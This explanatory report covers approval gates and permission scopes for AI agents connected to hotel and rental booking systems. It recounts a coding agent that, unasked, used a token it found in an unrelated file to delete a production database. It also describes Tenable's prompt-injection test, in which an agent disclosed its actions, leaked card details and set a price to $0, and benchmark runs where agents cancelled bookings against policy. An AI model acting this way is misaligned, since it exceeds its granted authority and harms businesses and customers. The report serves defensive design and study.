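# Permission checks and approval gates for AI agents connected to booking and property management systems

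## What happens between an AI agent's decision and a change in a booking system?

Hotels and landlords use a property management system (PMS) to keep records of reservations or leases, rooms or flats, rates, charges and work orders. Booking systems, which belong to hotels or to marketplaces such as Booking.com, sell stays using availability and prices from the PMS or a copy of its data. Until recently, only staff and conventional programs, which follow steps a developer wrote in advance, changed these records. Since late 2025, software vendors have begun to let AI agents change them too.

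An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so the model can take actions as well as produce text. A model without tools can only give advice. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes this older arrangement, in which the model suggests a list of steps and "you become its hands". Granados rightly considers this a waste of time, but in a hotel it was also an unintended safeguard, because a clerk who retypes a departure date has the reservation on the screen and may notice that the name is wrong.

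A tool call is a structured request from the model to run a named function with given arguments, such as cancelling reservation 4417. A connector is the software that offers a business system's functions to an agent as tools. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which AI assistants discover and call tools. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced MCP in 2024. By July 2026 developers were downloading MCP software kits more than 400 million times a month, a fourfold rise within the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

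A connector gets into the PMS by presenting a token, a secret string that proves what a program may do. A token's scope is the set of operations and records it covers. Apaleo, a hotel PMS with unusually full public documentation, names most scopes by resource and action. For example, "reservations.read" lets a program look at reservations, and "reservations.manage" lets it change them. A role is a named set of permissions for people or agents with a certain job, such as front desk or revenue manager. When a program acts for a signed-in employee, the program must hold the scope and the employee's role must permit the operation, according to Apaleo's *Scopes and permissions*.

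### One request, from message to record

The managers of a hypothetical 80-room hotel have set up an agent to answer guests' texts around the clock, mostly about breakfast and parking. They have also given it five tools, which reach the property management system (PMS) through a connector.

| Tool in the invented hotel | Arguments | What the call changes |
|---|---|---|
| read_reservation | reservation number | Nothing; it returns name, dates, room, rate and balance |
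| extend_stay | reservation number, new departure date | The dates, the number of rooms left to sell, the bill |
| change_rate | rate plan, dates, new price | The price of every room on that plan for those dates |
| issue_refund | reservation number, amount | The guest's balance and the hotel's bank account |
| cancel_reservation | reservation number | The booking's status; the room goes back on sale |

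At 10:40 p.m. on Thursday 8 October 2026, a guest in room 212 of the invented hotel asks to stay an extra night. The guest's reservation, number 4417, ends the next morning.

The program that runs the agent gathers the hotel's standing instructions, the list of tools, the conversation so far and the new message into one text, and passes that text to the model. The model generates a continuation. It could be a reply to the guest, but here it is a call to read_reservation. The program runs the call and adds the result to the text, and the model then generates a second call. In MCP's format, without the routine fields, it looks like this:

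```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "extend_stay",
    "arguments": {
      "reservation": "4417",
      "new_departure": "2026-10-10"
    }
  }
}
```

At this point the reservation has not changed. The model's tool call has no effect until the program around the model (called the client in MCP) sends it to the connector. The client is therefore the first place where the call can be stopped. A hotel can add a pre-execution check here, which is software outside the model that tests each tool call against policy (the hotel's rules in a form that software can evaluate). It can also add an approval gate, which holds the action until an authorised person accepts or rejects it.

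MCP does not oblige anyone to do either. Its tools are "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them on its own, based on the context. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) states that there should always be a person able to deny a call, and that clients should ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. The specification lists the human approver under SHOULD, a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason, rather than MUST, an obligation. A guest-messaging line adds a further difficulty because the confirmation is meant for the user. The user of the invented hotel's agent is the guest, who would be approving their own request.

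The connector is the second place, and the specification is stricter here. A connector must validate every input, control access and limit the rate of calls. Validation catches a missing date or a date in the wrong format. The connector then translates the tool call into operations the PMS offers, which can require a choice. Extending a stay in Apaleo, for example, takes two operations. According to Apaleo's *Extend the stay*, the developer first fetches the offers available for the new dates and then amends the reservation using the data from one of them. Apaleo lets developers wait for the user to choose an offer or "use your magic to determine the best". Its sample response includes a non-refundable rate, under which the hotel keeps the price of the whole stay if the guest cancels, so a guest who asked for one more night may end up with cancellation terms that nobody mentioned.

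The amend request also includes more than the new date. The example in Apaleo's *Upgrade rooms* begins with both an arrival time and a departure time, so an error in building the request can change the one that was meant to stay the same. Apaleo calls the operation powerful and advises against constructing its input from scratch.

The last check happens in the PMS's own interface, which rejects some changes. Under Apaleo's definition, the amend operation requires a token with the scope "reservations.manage". A program without the necessary permission gets a 403 error, and faulty request data produce a 422. What can be changed also depends on the reservation's status. Staff or software can change every field of a confirmed reservation, only the nights still to come once the guest has checked in, and nothing after check-out or cancellation. A second version of the operation works regardless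 of availability or restrictions, but it requires a separate scope, which a hotel can withhold.

Guesty, whose software manages short-term rentals, handles overrides differently. Its ordinary update request has two optional fields, one to ignore the calendar and one to ignore the listing's terms. Its *Update a reservation* page warns that using them may lead to an overbooking. If a connector passed every field through, the model could fill in these two.

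In the invented example, Friday night is free and the token is valid, so the PMS accepts the request. It returns a success code, and reservation 4417 now ends on Saturday. The sequence has taken a few seconds.

Suppose the model had generated 4471 instead of 4417. If 4471 is another current reservation with a free night after it, the request still passes every test described so far, because the tool exists, the date is well formed, the token has the right scope and a room is available. The PMS then adds a night to another guest's stay and bill. It can check whether the program may amend reservations and whether the amendment is possible, but not whether the guest asked for it, whether the person texting is the person on the booking, or whether the duty manager promised room 212 to somebody else by telephone an hour ago. If the hotel has put no check in front of the PMS, nobody checks the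 model's output on these points before the booking changes.

Scopes are broader than tools. In Apaleo, the scope that permits extensions also permits cancellations, check-ins, no-show markings and the removal of city tax. If the managers of the invented hotel took cancel_reservation off the agent's list, the model would no longer have the tool, but a token with that scope could still be used to cancel reservations.

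The MCP specification recommends that the client return execution errors to the model so that it can correct its arguments and try again. This is sensible for a badly formatted date, but the model can also use a refusal to choose its next attempt. If it cannot extend a stay at the guest's current rate, for example, it may try another rate.

Some booking interfaces separate proposing a change from confirming it. Agoda's *Amend Bookings* describes a date change on the travel marketplace as two calls: a review call checks whether the change is feasible and returns the extra charge or refund without altering the booking, and a confirm call makes the change. SynXis, a hotel reservation system, has a status called PendingModify for changes that await confirmation, but it deducts the room from inventory in the meantime, so even an unconfirmed change affects sales. In both designs, a hotel can put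 a check before the confirmation, but it has to add that check itself, because an agent with access to both calls can make them back to back.

### How one change spreads

A wrong entry in a PMS is a bigger problem than one in a single database because hotels connect their PMS to a lot of other software. *Apaleo becomes first property management platform to launch MCP server* (Hancz, 2025) gives the example of an agent that changes a booking. The agent would take availability and rates from the PMS, look up the guest's loyalty status in the customer database, confirm with housekeeping and create a payment link.

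Much of the traffic also runs in the opposite direction, with no agent involved. A PMS can send an automatic message, known as a webhook, to every program that has subscribed to a given kind of event. Apaleo's *Configure webhooks* lists well over a hundred event types, including amended and cancelled reservations, charges added to a folio (the guest's bill), changes in a folio's balance, posted refunds and changed rate plans. Mews' *General Webhooks* documents a similar service in another hotel PMS.

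In the invented hotel, extending reservation 4417 sets off changes in several programs. The channel manager, which tells marketplaces how many rooms are left, takes a room off sale for Friday night. The PMS adds a night's charge to the folio. The messaging program sends the guest a confirmation with the new total, and the housekeeping list for Friday morning changes room 212 from a full departure clean to a quick tidy. Each program is working as designed, and none has cause to flag a record that arrived through the proper interface.

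Subscribers normally receive an event within 60 seconds, according to Apaleo's *Best practices for webhooks*. A night manager who spots a mistaken extension at 11:15 p.m. is about half an hour too late to intercept it and can only send a correction. Corrections can also cause problems, because Apaleo delivers events in no particular order and sometimes more than once. A subscriber may receive notice of a reservation's cancellation before notice of its creation. Developers are supposed to sort events by timestamp and discard duplicates. If they don't, their program may treat the mistake as the latest update.

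Some mistakes cannot be fully corrected. If the agent in the invented hotel wrongly cancels a booking on a full weekend, the room returns to the marketplaces, and a new guest may book it before anyone notices. Restoring the first reservation then leaves the hotel with two guests for one room. If the model drops a digit and puts a €180 room on sale at €18, the hotel must honour or dispute every booking made in the next few minutes. A small difference in a call can also have a large effect. Apaleo lets a hotel set aside rooms for a group as a block, and setting the block's status to "Definite" withdraws those rooms from sale elsewhere, instead of "Tentative", which leaves them on sale.

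### What connectors could do in 2026

The reach of real products varies a great deal, and the word "connector" on a vendor's page reveals little about it.

Apaleo's connector is the broadest of the four here. *Run your hotel by asking* promises staff that they can do anything the company's open interface can do, from inside Claude, ChatGPT or another assistant. Examples include extending a guest's stay by a night, moving a late check-out fee to another folio, and creating 23 reservations from a spreadsheet. Apaleo's trial documentation counted about 230 tools in nine areas, including bookings, finance, rate plans and property settings. It also warned that a model's unexpected or hallucinated output might lead to "unintended actions on data", and it limited the connector to test accounts. The current product page invites hotels to connect live data, with separate roles for reading and managing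 and a preview before each change. But the trial documentation also covered what it called headless agents, which fetch a token with a program's own credentials, so no user signs in and no one need be at a chat window when the agent proposes a change.

Yardi sells software to landlords, investors and property managers, and its Virtuoso connector lets Claude change maintenance records as well as read data. Anthropic's *Yardi Virtuoso*, an entry in the directory of connectors for Claude, focuses its description on querying financial models and portfolio data, but two of the five tools it lists can change records. One creates a work order and the other marks a work order as complete. The other three search work orders or help with autocompletion. The completion tool needs particular care, since a leak marked complete by mistake can drop off the list of open repairs before anyone has fixed it.

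AppFolio, whose property management software has nearly 23,000 customers by its own count (AppFolio 2026), instead gives its connector a single tool, "chat". Claude uses it to communicate with Realm-X, AppFolio's own AI suite, and can start workflows in leasing, maintenance, accounting and communications (Anthropic, *AppFolio Realm-X*). The workflows run inside AppFolio's Performance Platform, under that platform's existing rules (AppFolio 2026). According to AppFolio's help page, Claude shows the user a confirmation card before any change to data. This design limits what an independent check in front of the connector can do. A rule can test the amount in a refund call, but it can do much less with a "chat" call, which presumably contains a request in ordinary English, because the structured action is created only later, on AppFolio's side.

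Booking.com's connector cannot make changes in the booking system. It serves approved partners who build travel assistants, and its tools search for accommodation and other travel services. *About Booking.com MCP server* states that order creation is not currently part of the integration. However, a separate interface for partners, covered in *Modify an order*, can change the dates of an existing reservation or its card details, with one type of change per request and at least five minutes between requests. A partner's developer could wrap that interface as a tool, which would let an assistant make changes that the connector does not support.

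Vendors' claims to be first need some care. On 10 September 2025 Yardi (2025) announced what it called the first property management connector for Claude, then in early access. Twelve days later Apaleo claimed to be the first property management platform in the hospitality industry to launch an MCP server. Both can be true, because Apaleo's claim covers hotels and Yardi's covers one assistant. A later claim is harder to accept. On 16 June Yardi (2026) described itself as the only property management software provider with an MCP connector on Anthropic's marketplace, but a week earlier Odell (2026), in *AppFolio Connects Realm-X to Anthropic’s Claude*, had announced that Realm-X was available as a connector within Claude. Launch dates are also a poor guide to actual use. PhocusWire reported that Stephan Wiesener, Apaleo's chief technology officer, said in September 2025 that the server moved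 agentic AI "out of the lab" and into live hotels. Yet Apaleo's announcement invited readers to join a trial group, and the trial documentation ruled out connecting a live hotel.

The actions a connector can take may change after a hotel has approved it. MCP allows the list of tools to change over time, and Anthropic tells users of its directory that it does not control which tools developers offer and cannot verify that they will stay the same. A landlord who connected an assistant to search work orders may later find that the assistant can also close them.

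## How have agents altered or destroyed booking records?

An agent can change booking records without using a connector. If it can run commands on a developer's computer and finds a token there, it can send requests directly to the company that hosts the database. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the reservations of several car-rental firms this way.

The firms used software from PocketOS, a small company founded by Jer Crane, to handle reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. PocketOS kept its database with Railway, a cloud host. The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's flagship model at the time. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, published on X the day after, is the main source for the sequence of events. Railway and Crane agree about the request that destroyed the data and what the token allowed,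 but not about whether a token with narrower permissions was available.

### The deletion at PocketOS

Cursor was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before release. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning roughly that one program's login details did not match those another required. A developer would normally correct the details or ask a colleague for them. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, the agent set out to delete a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway keeps a database's files.

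Deleting a volume requires a token, so the agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token so that Railway's command-line tool could add and remove web domains. According to Crane, nobody at the company knew it could do anything else.

The agent then sent Railway a single request containing the token, the name of an operation (volumeDelete) and the identifier of a volume. That volume held the live production database, which contained the rental firms' reservations. Railway's software accepted the token and, without asking for confirmation, deleted the volume and its backups in nine seconds.

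When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent produced a text that news reports quoted as a confession. It stated that the agent had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that AI systems generate such statements from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. The text is therefore weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a model asked to explain a disaster will probably produce something contrite whether or not the explanation is accurate.

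The text is more useful for the rules it quotes. One prohibited the agent from running destructive git commands unless the user explicitly requested them (git is the program developers use to track versions of their code). Read literally, that rule did not cover deleting a cloud volume, which is not a git command. Another rule, in capitals, forbade guessing. It does cover the deletion, but it contains no condition that software could test. Crane presents the episode as a breach of explicit safety rules. The deletion did violate the spirit of those rules, but the git rule's wording also left a gap, and nothing outside the model enforced either rule.

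Cursor's documentation, as quoted by Crane, describes guardrails that can stop commands "that could alter or destroy production environments" and advises that a person approve privileged operations. Crane does not say whether PocketOS had set Cursor to ask before running commands, so it is unclear whether a control failed or was switched off. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had explained its part in the incident by the time the data was recovered. At least one Cursor control had failed before the PocketOS incident. Crane writes that in December 2025 a Cursor team member acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to limit an agent to read-only operations until the user approves. An agent had kept executing commands after its user typed an instruction not to run anything.

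The deletion almost certainly happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane refers to "one Friday afternoon" and describes 23 April as the day before the incident. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026) and Live Science also give the 24th. Other reports give 25 April, the day Crane's post appeared. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

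### What the rental desks lost and got back

Customers arrived on Saturday morning to collect their rental cars, but the bookings had been lost and the staff at the desks had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored the most recent backup it could find, which was three months old. The software ran again, but every reservation and customer account created since that backup was missing.

Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct their bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendar entries and confirmation e-mails. These records were patchy. A payment record shows who paid and how much, but not necessarily which car the firm had promised or for how long. The accounts of firms that had joined PocketOS within the previous 90 days were missing from the restored database, but Stripe continued to bill them. Crane expected that to take weeks to sort out.

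*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced on Sunday 26 April that Railway had recovered the data. (Tom's Hardware dates the post 27 April, possibly because of a time zone difference.) Railway's founder, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the data was restored 30 minutes after he and Crane connected. Crane had first alerted Cooper and a colleague publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later still didn't know whether recovery was possible. These timings can both be right, since they start from different moments. The longer one matters more to a rental desk, because a reservation restored on Sunday doesn't help a customer who came for a car on Saturday.

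Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the company's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Besides the backups that customers configure, Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails. The agent's request also triggered the deletion of the backup records, so the backups looked unavailable in the customer's dashboard. Early reports that the agent had permanently destroyed three months of reservations were therefore wrong, though PocketOS could not have known that on the Saturday. Recovery presumably still left some records to reconcile, since the rental firms had been working in the old copy in the meantime.

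### Could the token have been narrower?

Crane claimed that customers could not scope Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource, and that every token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab replied that Railway had four layers of access and that the token in question was of the broadest kind. According to Abdelwahab, "the right scope existed", but the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

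Railway's documentation supports parts of both accounts. The types below come from Railway's *Public API*, and the access levels for OAuth (a standard that lets a user grant an application limited access) come from Railway's guidance for AI agents as of August 2026. The last column is an inference from the documented limits.

| Type of access | What it reaches | Would it have stopped the deletion? |
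|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can reach, in all workspaces | No; this was the type the agent found |
| Workspace token | Everything in one workspace | Only if production was in a different workspace |
| Project token | One environment in one project | Yes, if PocketOS had created it for staging; probably not if for production |
| OAuth grant | The workspaces or projects the user selects, at viewer, member or admin level | Yes, if it left out the production project or was for viewing only |

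Crane was wrong about environments but right about operations, at least for ordinary tokens. An August 2025 copy of Railway's *Public API Reference*, from eight months before the incident, already describes project tokens that work in a single environment. But PocketOS needed a token that could only manage domains, and the documentation lists none. Even the narrowest token for its live website's domains would have covered the production environment, and could probably have deleted the production volume too. Abdelwahab's remark that the right scope existed is therefore a bit generous to Railway.

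Customers had noticed the gap. In *API Token Read Only Access* on Railway's forum, mariocodesforfun asked whether a token could be limited to reading, and was told that a token inherits its user's access, so a customer could invite another user with a lesser role and create the token from that account. This works, but few people would think of it when they only want to add a domain. Another user later asked for a read-only token specifically for working with AI agents.

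Neither side disputes that the form misled people. Crane says it gave no warning of what the token could do, and Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest path produced more access than the work required. According to Railway's documentation, a user who selects "No workspace" when creating a token still gets the broadest type in December 2026, though the label could easily suggest the opposite.

### What Railway changed

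Before the incident, Railway waited 48 hours to delete a volume when a customer requested the deletion in the dashboard, and it allowed the customer to undo the request. Deletions requested through the API, the interface for software, took effect immediately. Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts had always relied on requests running as soon as they arrived. Cooper said the agent had used a "legacy endpoint" without the delay.

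Railway had documented this behaviour, and another customer had already lost a database to it. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that two volumes attached at the same location had stopped the database from starting. The customer then deleted the wrong one through the API. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* carried the same warning. The customer's post mentions no agent, and the thread records no recovery, although Railway restored PocketOS's data from off-site copies two weeks later.

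Railway's *Changelog #0288*, from 1 May 2026, announced a 48-hour window for undoing volume deletions made through the API, as in the dashboard. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups. The window seems to be fixed. When a customer asked Railway in August to hard-delete an unwanted volume, the automatic reply in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026) said that the window could not be shortened and that staff could not speed it up. A fixed window is a good safeguard against agents because an agent that sends a second request, or persuades support staff to help, still has to wait.

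The change would have spared PocketOS most of the weekend's disruption, because the company noticed the loss within minutes and could have reversed it itself. But a volume deleted at 4 p.m. on a Friday can't be restored with the undo button after 4 p.m. on Sunday, so a company whose staff first look on Monday morning would be too late. The delay also applies only to whole volumes. If an agent with the database's password deletes every row in the reservations table, only a backup can restore the rows.

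In December 2026, Railway's *Backups* still listed the caveat that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. Railway now deletes them after a delay, but a customer who wants copies that survive the loss of the volume has to keep them elsewhere. One customer did this soon after reading Crane's post, by adding a separate backup to the standard ones, according to a reply to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*.

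Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's own MCP connector, which offers a fixed set of tools, uses short-lived tokens that stay out of the developer's files, and lets the user choose which projects the agent can access. These features are sensible, but they don't support Abdelwahab's conclusion that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" with predefined tools. The PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's tools and deleted the volume using an old token it had found. An agent with a well-designed connector can do the same if such a token is on the disk. Railway's optional "Guardrails", which let administrators disable certain actions, would not have prevented the deletion either, because the two policies then available restricted only public domains and public network connections.

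### Tenable's travel agent

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (December 2025) describes a test of what happens when a customer tries to deceive an agent, which nobody did in the PocketOS case. Tenable, a security company, built an AI travel agent with Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product that lets office staff build agents without writing code. The researchers connected the agent to a file of invented customers and credit card details in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents and lists, and then attacked the agent.

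The agent could create a reservation, fetch one to send a summary, and update one when a client wanted new dates or more guests. It could also look up the prices of extras such as a spa day. Tenable gave it restrictive instructions and expected it to do all this without staff.

The researchers first asked the agent which actions it could perform, and it declined to answer. They then reworded the request to look like part of the agent's own instructions, and the agent listed every action with a description. This is a simple form of prompt injection, in which text in a message, document or tool result leads a model to follow someone else's instructions. The researchers changed no records at this step, but they now knew which actions to try next.

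The researchers then tried to get other customers' bookings. Tenable had chosen an action that fetches a single item, expecting each client to see one reservation at a time. But that limit applies to each call, and a model can make many calls. When the researchers asked for three reservations with consecutive numbers, the agent ran the action three times and returned all three records in one message, including card details. The agent seems to have required no proof of identity except the reservation number, which is easy to guess when numbers are consecutive.

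In the last step, the researchers used another injected instruction to get the agent to change the trip's price from $1,000 to $0. The update action was meant to let clients change their dates, but it could write to every field in the record, including the price.

In its headline, Tenable attributes both the leaked card details and the free trip to prompt injection. This is misleading for the card details, because Tenable describes the request that exposed them as straightforward. An honest client trying to compare three bookings could have received the same strangers' details by mistyping the booking numbers. Only getting the list of actions and changing the price required manipulating the model.

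Tenable's test is limited evidence, because Tenable sells a product for finding such weaknesses and attacked an agent it had designed itself. It reports its successes but not how many attempts it made, so the test shows that these failures can happen but not how often. A SharePoint list is also an easier target than a booking system. It has no rate plans to check a price against, so it accepts a trip priced at $0. In Apaleo, where software changes a stay through an offer, the price at least starts from a rate the hotel has set up.

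Still, a real hotel could easily repeat these mistakes. In the invented hotel, read_reservation needs only a reservation number. If nothing ties that number to the person texting, the guest in room 212 can ask about reservation 4417 and then about 4418 and 4419. The extend_stay tool is safer because it has no price field that a guest could persuade the model to set to zero. But the agent also has change_rate and issue_refund, which take an amount of money.

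### Which controls were missing

The two cases involve four separate causes. The first is an unprompted guess, where the model generates a harmful action that nobody asked for. The second is manipulation, where the model follows instructions from someone who should not be giving them. The third is excess authority, where the agent's token or tools permit more than its task requires. The fourth is a receiving system with no check of its own, which carries out any request made with a valid token.

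Crane blamed the PocketOS deletion on Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups together, which seems closer to the truth than picking a single cause. Cooper spoke of a "rogue customer AI", and the AI Incident Database's automatic classification lists the AI as the main cause and files the event under lack of capability or robustness. But on 13 April the same request deleted the wrong volume, apparently without any agent, so the missing delay was dangerous whoever made the mistake. Tenable's leaked records did not require a guess or a manipulated model either. A more reliable model would have made the PocketOS deletion less likely, but would not have helped with the 13 April loss or the Tenable leak.

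The table matches each step with a control that would have stopped it.

| Step | Main cause | Missing control |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS: the agent turns from a login problem to deleting a volume | Unprompted guess | A check outside the model that holds destructive commands for a person |
| PocketOS: the agent picks up a token meant for domains | Excess authority | Storing the token where the agent cannot read it |
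| PocketOS: work in staging reaches production | Excess authority | A token for the staging environment only |
| Railway: the volume goes immediately | No check at the receiving system | Delayed deletion, or confirmation through a channel the agent cannot use |
| Railway: the backups go with it | No check at the receiving system | A copy elsewhere, under a separate login |
| Tenable: the agent lists its actions | Manipulated model | No dependable one; narrow tools make the list less useful |
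| Tenable: the agent returns other customers' records | Excess authority | Limiting lookups to the verified customer, and keeping card details out of the file |
| Tenable: the price drops to $0 | Manipulated model and excess authority | An update tool without a price field, or a check of the price against the rate |

Some of these controls are less certain than they look in a table. A check in front of a connector would not have intercepted the PocketOS request, because the agent sent it from the command line. The check would have had to be where Cursor runs commands, or on the network between the developer's computer and Railway. Even if it had held the request for approval, the developer would have seen the word "volumeDelete" and a string of letters and digits, with nothing to indicate that the volume was the live one. Someone who believed the agent was tidying up staging might well have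 approved it.

Confirmation at the receiving system has a similar weakness. Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the operation by text message or email. Typing the name would not stop an agent with a valid token, because the agent could look it up through Railway's API, which lists the volumes in a project. A text message to the owner's phone is better, but it would interrupt every script that deletes volumes legitimately. This may be one reason Railway chose a delay, which lets scripts continue as before.

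Separating the causes also helps a company decide what to fix first. It cannot retrain the model or make an outside host add a delay, but it can search its developers' computers for old tokens right away, replace any with broad permissions, and keep a backup with a different provider. For agents that talk to customers, Tenable recommends limiting write access to the particular fields that the main tasks need, even if that means splitting up the data. In Tenable's own test, moving the price into a separate list that the update action could not reach would have stopped the injected instruction from changing it.

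## How often do agents break a booking desk's rules when only instructions restrain them?

The PocketOS agent broke its written rules, and attackers got around the restrictive instructions given to Tenable's travel agent. Neither case gives a rate, because nobody counted how often similar agents followed their rules. The best figures come from τ-bench (tau-bench), a test in which an agent staffs an invented airline's booking desk. The agent can change reservations, and only a written policy restrains it from breaking many of the airline's rules.

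### The airline test

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in two invented businesses, an online shop and an airline. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released the test in June 2024. The airline part has 50 tasks and a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent's instructions include the airline's policy, and it has 13 tools, six of which change the database. A second language model plays the customer, following a hidden script that sets out who the customer is, what they want and what they will accept instead.

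In the paper's main example, a customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. The agent looks up the reservation and finds a basic-economy ticket booked 21 hours earlier. The policy bars any change to such a ticket but allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The agent refuses the change and offers to cancel the ticket and book a new one. The customer decides only to cancel, and the agent calls the cancellation tool.

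A weaker model can break the same rule. *τ²-Bench*, a results page from OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many models, describes a run of the test's second version with GPT-4o mini, a small, old OpenAI model. The customer had no insurance and wanted to cancel a basic-economy ticket after the 24-hour window had closed. The agent retrieved the reservation, which showed all of this, but cancelled it anyway and promised a $208 refund. In another run of the same task, the same model refused.

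The cancellation tool accepted the forbidden call because that rule exists only in the policy. The tools enforce other rules themselves. For example, an agent gets an error if it tries to charge a payment method not in the customer's profile. Yao and colleagues deliberately left some rules out of the tools, since real agents often have the same freedom.

After each conversation, a program compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. It also searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed, such as the total saved. The agent gets no credit unless it passes both checks. This method is quick and objective, but it doesn't check the steps the agent took. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass even if it breaks the policy by making a change without the customer's explicit confirmation.

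### Succeeding every time

A booking desk gets the same kinds of request repeatedly, so an agent that is right most of the time may still cause regular trouble. To measure consistency, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k independent trials of a task, averaged over the tasks. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task has an 81% chance of succeeding twice in a row, but only about a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43).

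In practice, testers run each task n times, count the c successes and calculate

pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k trials out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain no failure. If an agent succeeds in three trials out of four, three of the six possible pairs are free of failures, so the estimate for k = 2 is 50%.

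Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different values of pass^k. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 43%. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth has a pass^8 of 90%. The second agent is much easier to manage, because a hotel can identify the requests that always fail and send them to staff.

### Scores from 2024 to late 2026

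In 2024 the best model, GPT-4o, succeeded on 35.2% of the airline tasks and 61.2% of the shop tasks. Its pass^8 in the shop was below 25%. These scores are now dated, but one experiment from the same paper is still useful. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the agent's instructions, GPT-4o's airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The written rules clearly had a large effect on what the model did, even though it failed two thirds of the tasks with them. The older GPT-3.5 fell only from 10.8% to 9.6%, probably because it could make little use of the policy.

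On 20 November 2026, GPT-5.1 led OpenRouter's airline table with 80.0%. Three weeks earlier, Claude Fable 5 led with 79.9% and GPT-5.1 had 77.1%. GPT-5.1's score varied by about four points between runs, so its move to first place means little.

Newer models do not reliably score higher. In the October table, GPT-6 Astra got 68.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 75.2%, slightly less than the much older Opus 4.5. Price also makes little difference. GLM 5.3 Flash got 75.6% at less than a cent per task, while Claude Fable 5 cost 92 cents. These very different models cluster just below 80%, so some of the remaining failures are probably caused by the test itself. OpenRouter uses the test to compare the companies that host models, not to measure model ability. It also warns that the simulated customer, played by Gemini 2.5 Flash, sometimes reveals its hidden script or ends a conversation before the agent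 has finished.

An 80% score can also make an agent look better than it is. In many of the tasks, the correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that refused every request would pass them.

Performance is much worse when the rules don't fit in the agent's instructions. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, which announced the test's third version in March 2026, describes a new banking desk whose rules are spread over 698 documents. GPT-5.2, the best model at the time, succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, and on 40% when Sierra gave it exactly the documents it needed. ZenML, which keeps a database of language-model deployments, reports that GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4% by May, with a pass^4 of 20.6%. If GPT-5.5 had a 37.4% chance on every task, its pass^4 would be about 2%, so it must be fairly dependable on some tasks and nearly always fail on others. A hotel group with a separate handbook for each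 property probably resembles the bank more than the airline.

### Wrong answer keys, and failures that harm nobody

Part of the improvement since 2024 comes from repairs to the test. Researchers at Princeton University reviewed the 50 original airline tasks and kept 26. *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists the faults in the other 24. Some answer keys had the wrong passenger details, and others required the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids cancelling. Some task descriptions were ambiguous, and some tasks were impossible because they involved dates in the past.

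*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Amazon, describes a task whose answer key contradicted the airline's rules. The agent may compensate a customer for a delayed flight with a certificate, but only after changing or cancelling the reservation. The customer in this task wants neither, so the agent should issue nothing. The answer key expected a $150 certificate, so an agent could pass only by breaking the rule.

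Sierra's third version of the benchmark includes corrections from Amazon, Anthropic and others. *Τ-bench*, a wiki article on systems-analysis.ru, reports that 27 airline tasks were corrected and that airline scores rose by 14 to 20 points for the models Sierra retested. GPT-5 scored 62.5% on the official leaderboard before the corrections, according to Inspect Evals, a collection of AI tests. A gain of that size from corrections alone would cover much of the gap between GPT-5's score and today's 80%.

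Public tasks also carry a risk of cheating, deliberate or not. According to Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* page, the team removed one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's instructions contained examples from the test.

Even with correct answer keys, a failure rate doesn't measure how often agents cause harm. Yao and colleagues read 36 of GPT-4o's failures on the shop tasks and judged that the agent had misunderstood or ignored a rule in only a quarter of them. In the rest, it filled in a wrong detail, gave the customer wrong or incomplete information, or finished only part of the request. In one of OpenRouter's runs, an agent correctly downgraded five reservations but told the customer they had saved $14,965 instead of $23,553. It scored zero, the same as the agent that made the forbidden cancellation. The tasks also differ from real traffic. Guests at the hypothetical hotel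 mostly ask about breakfast, while Yao and colleagues wrote their tasks to be challenging.

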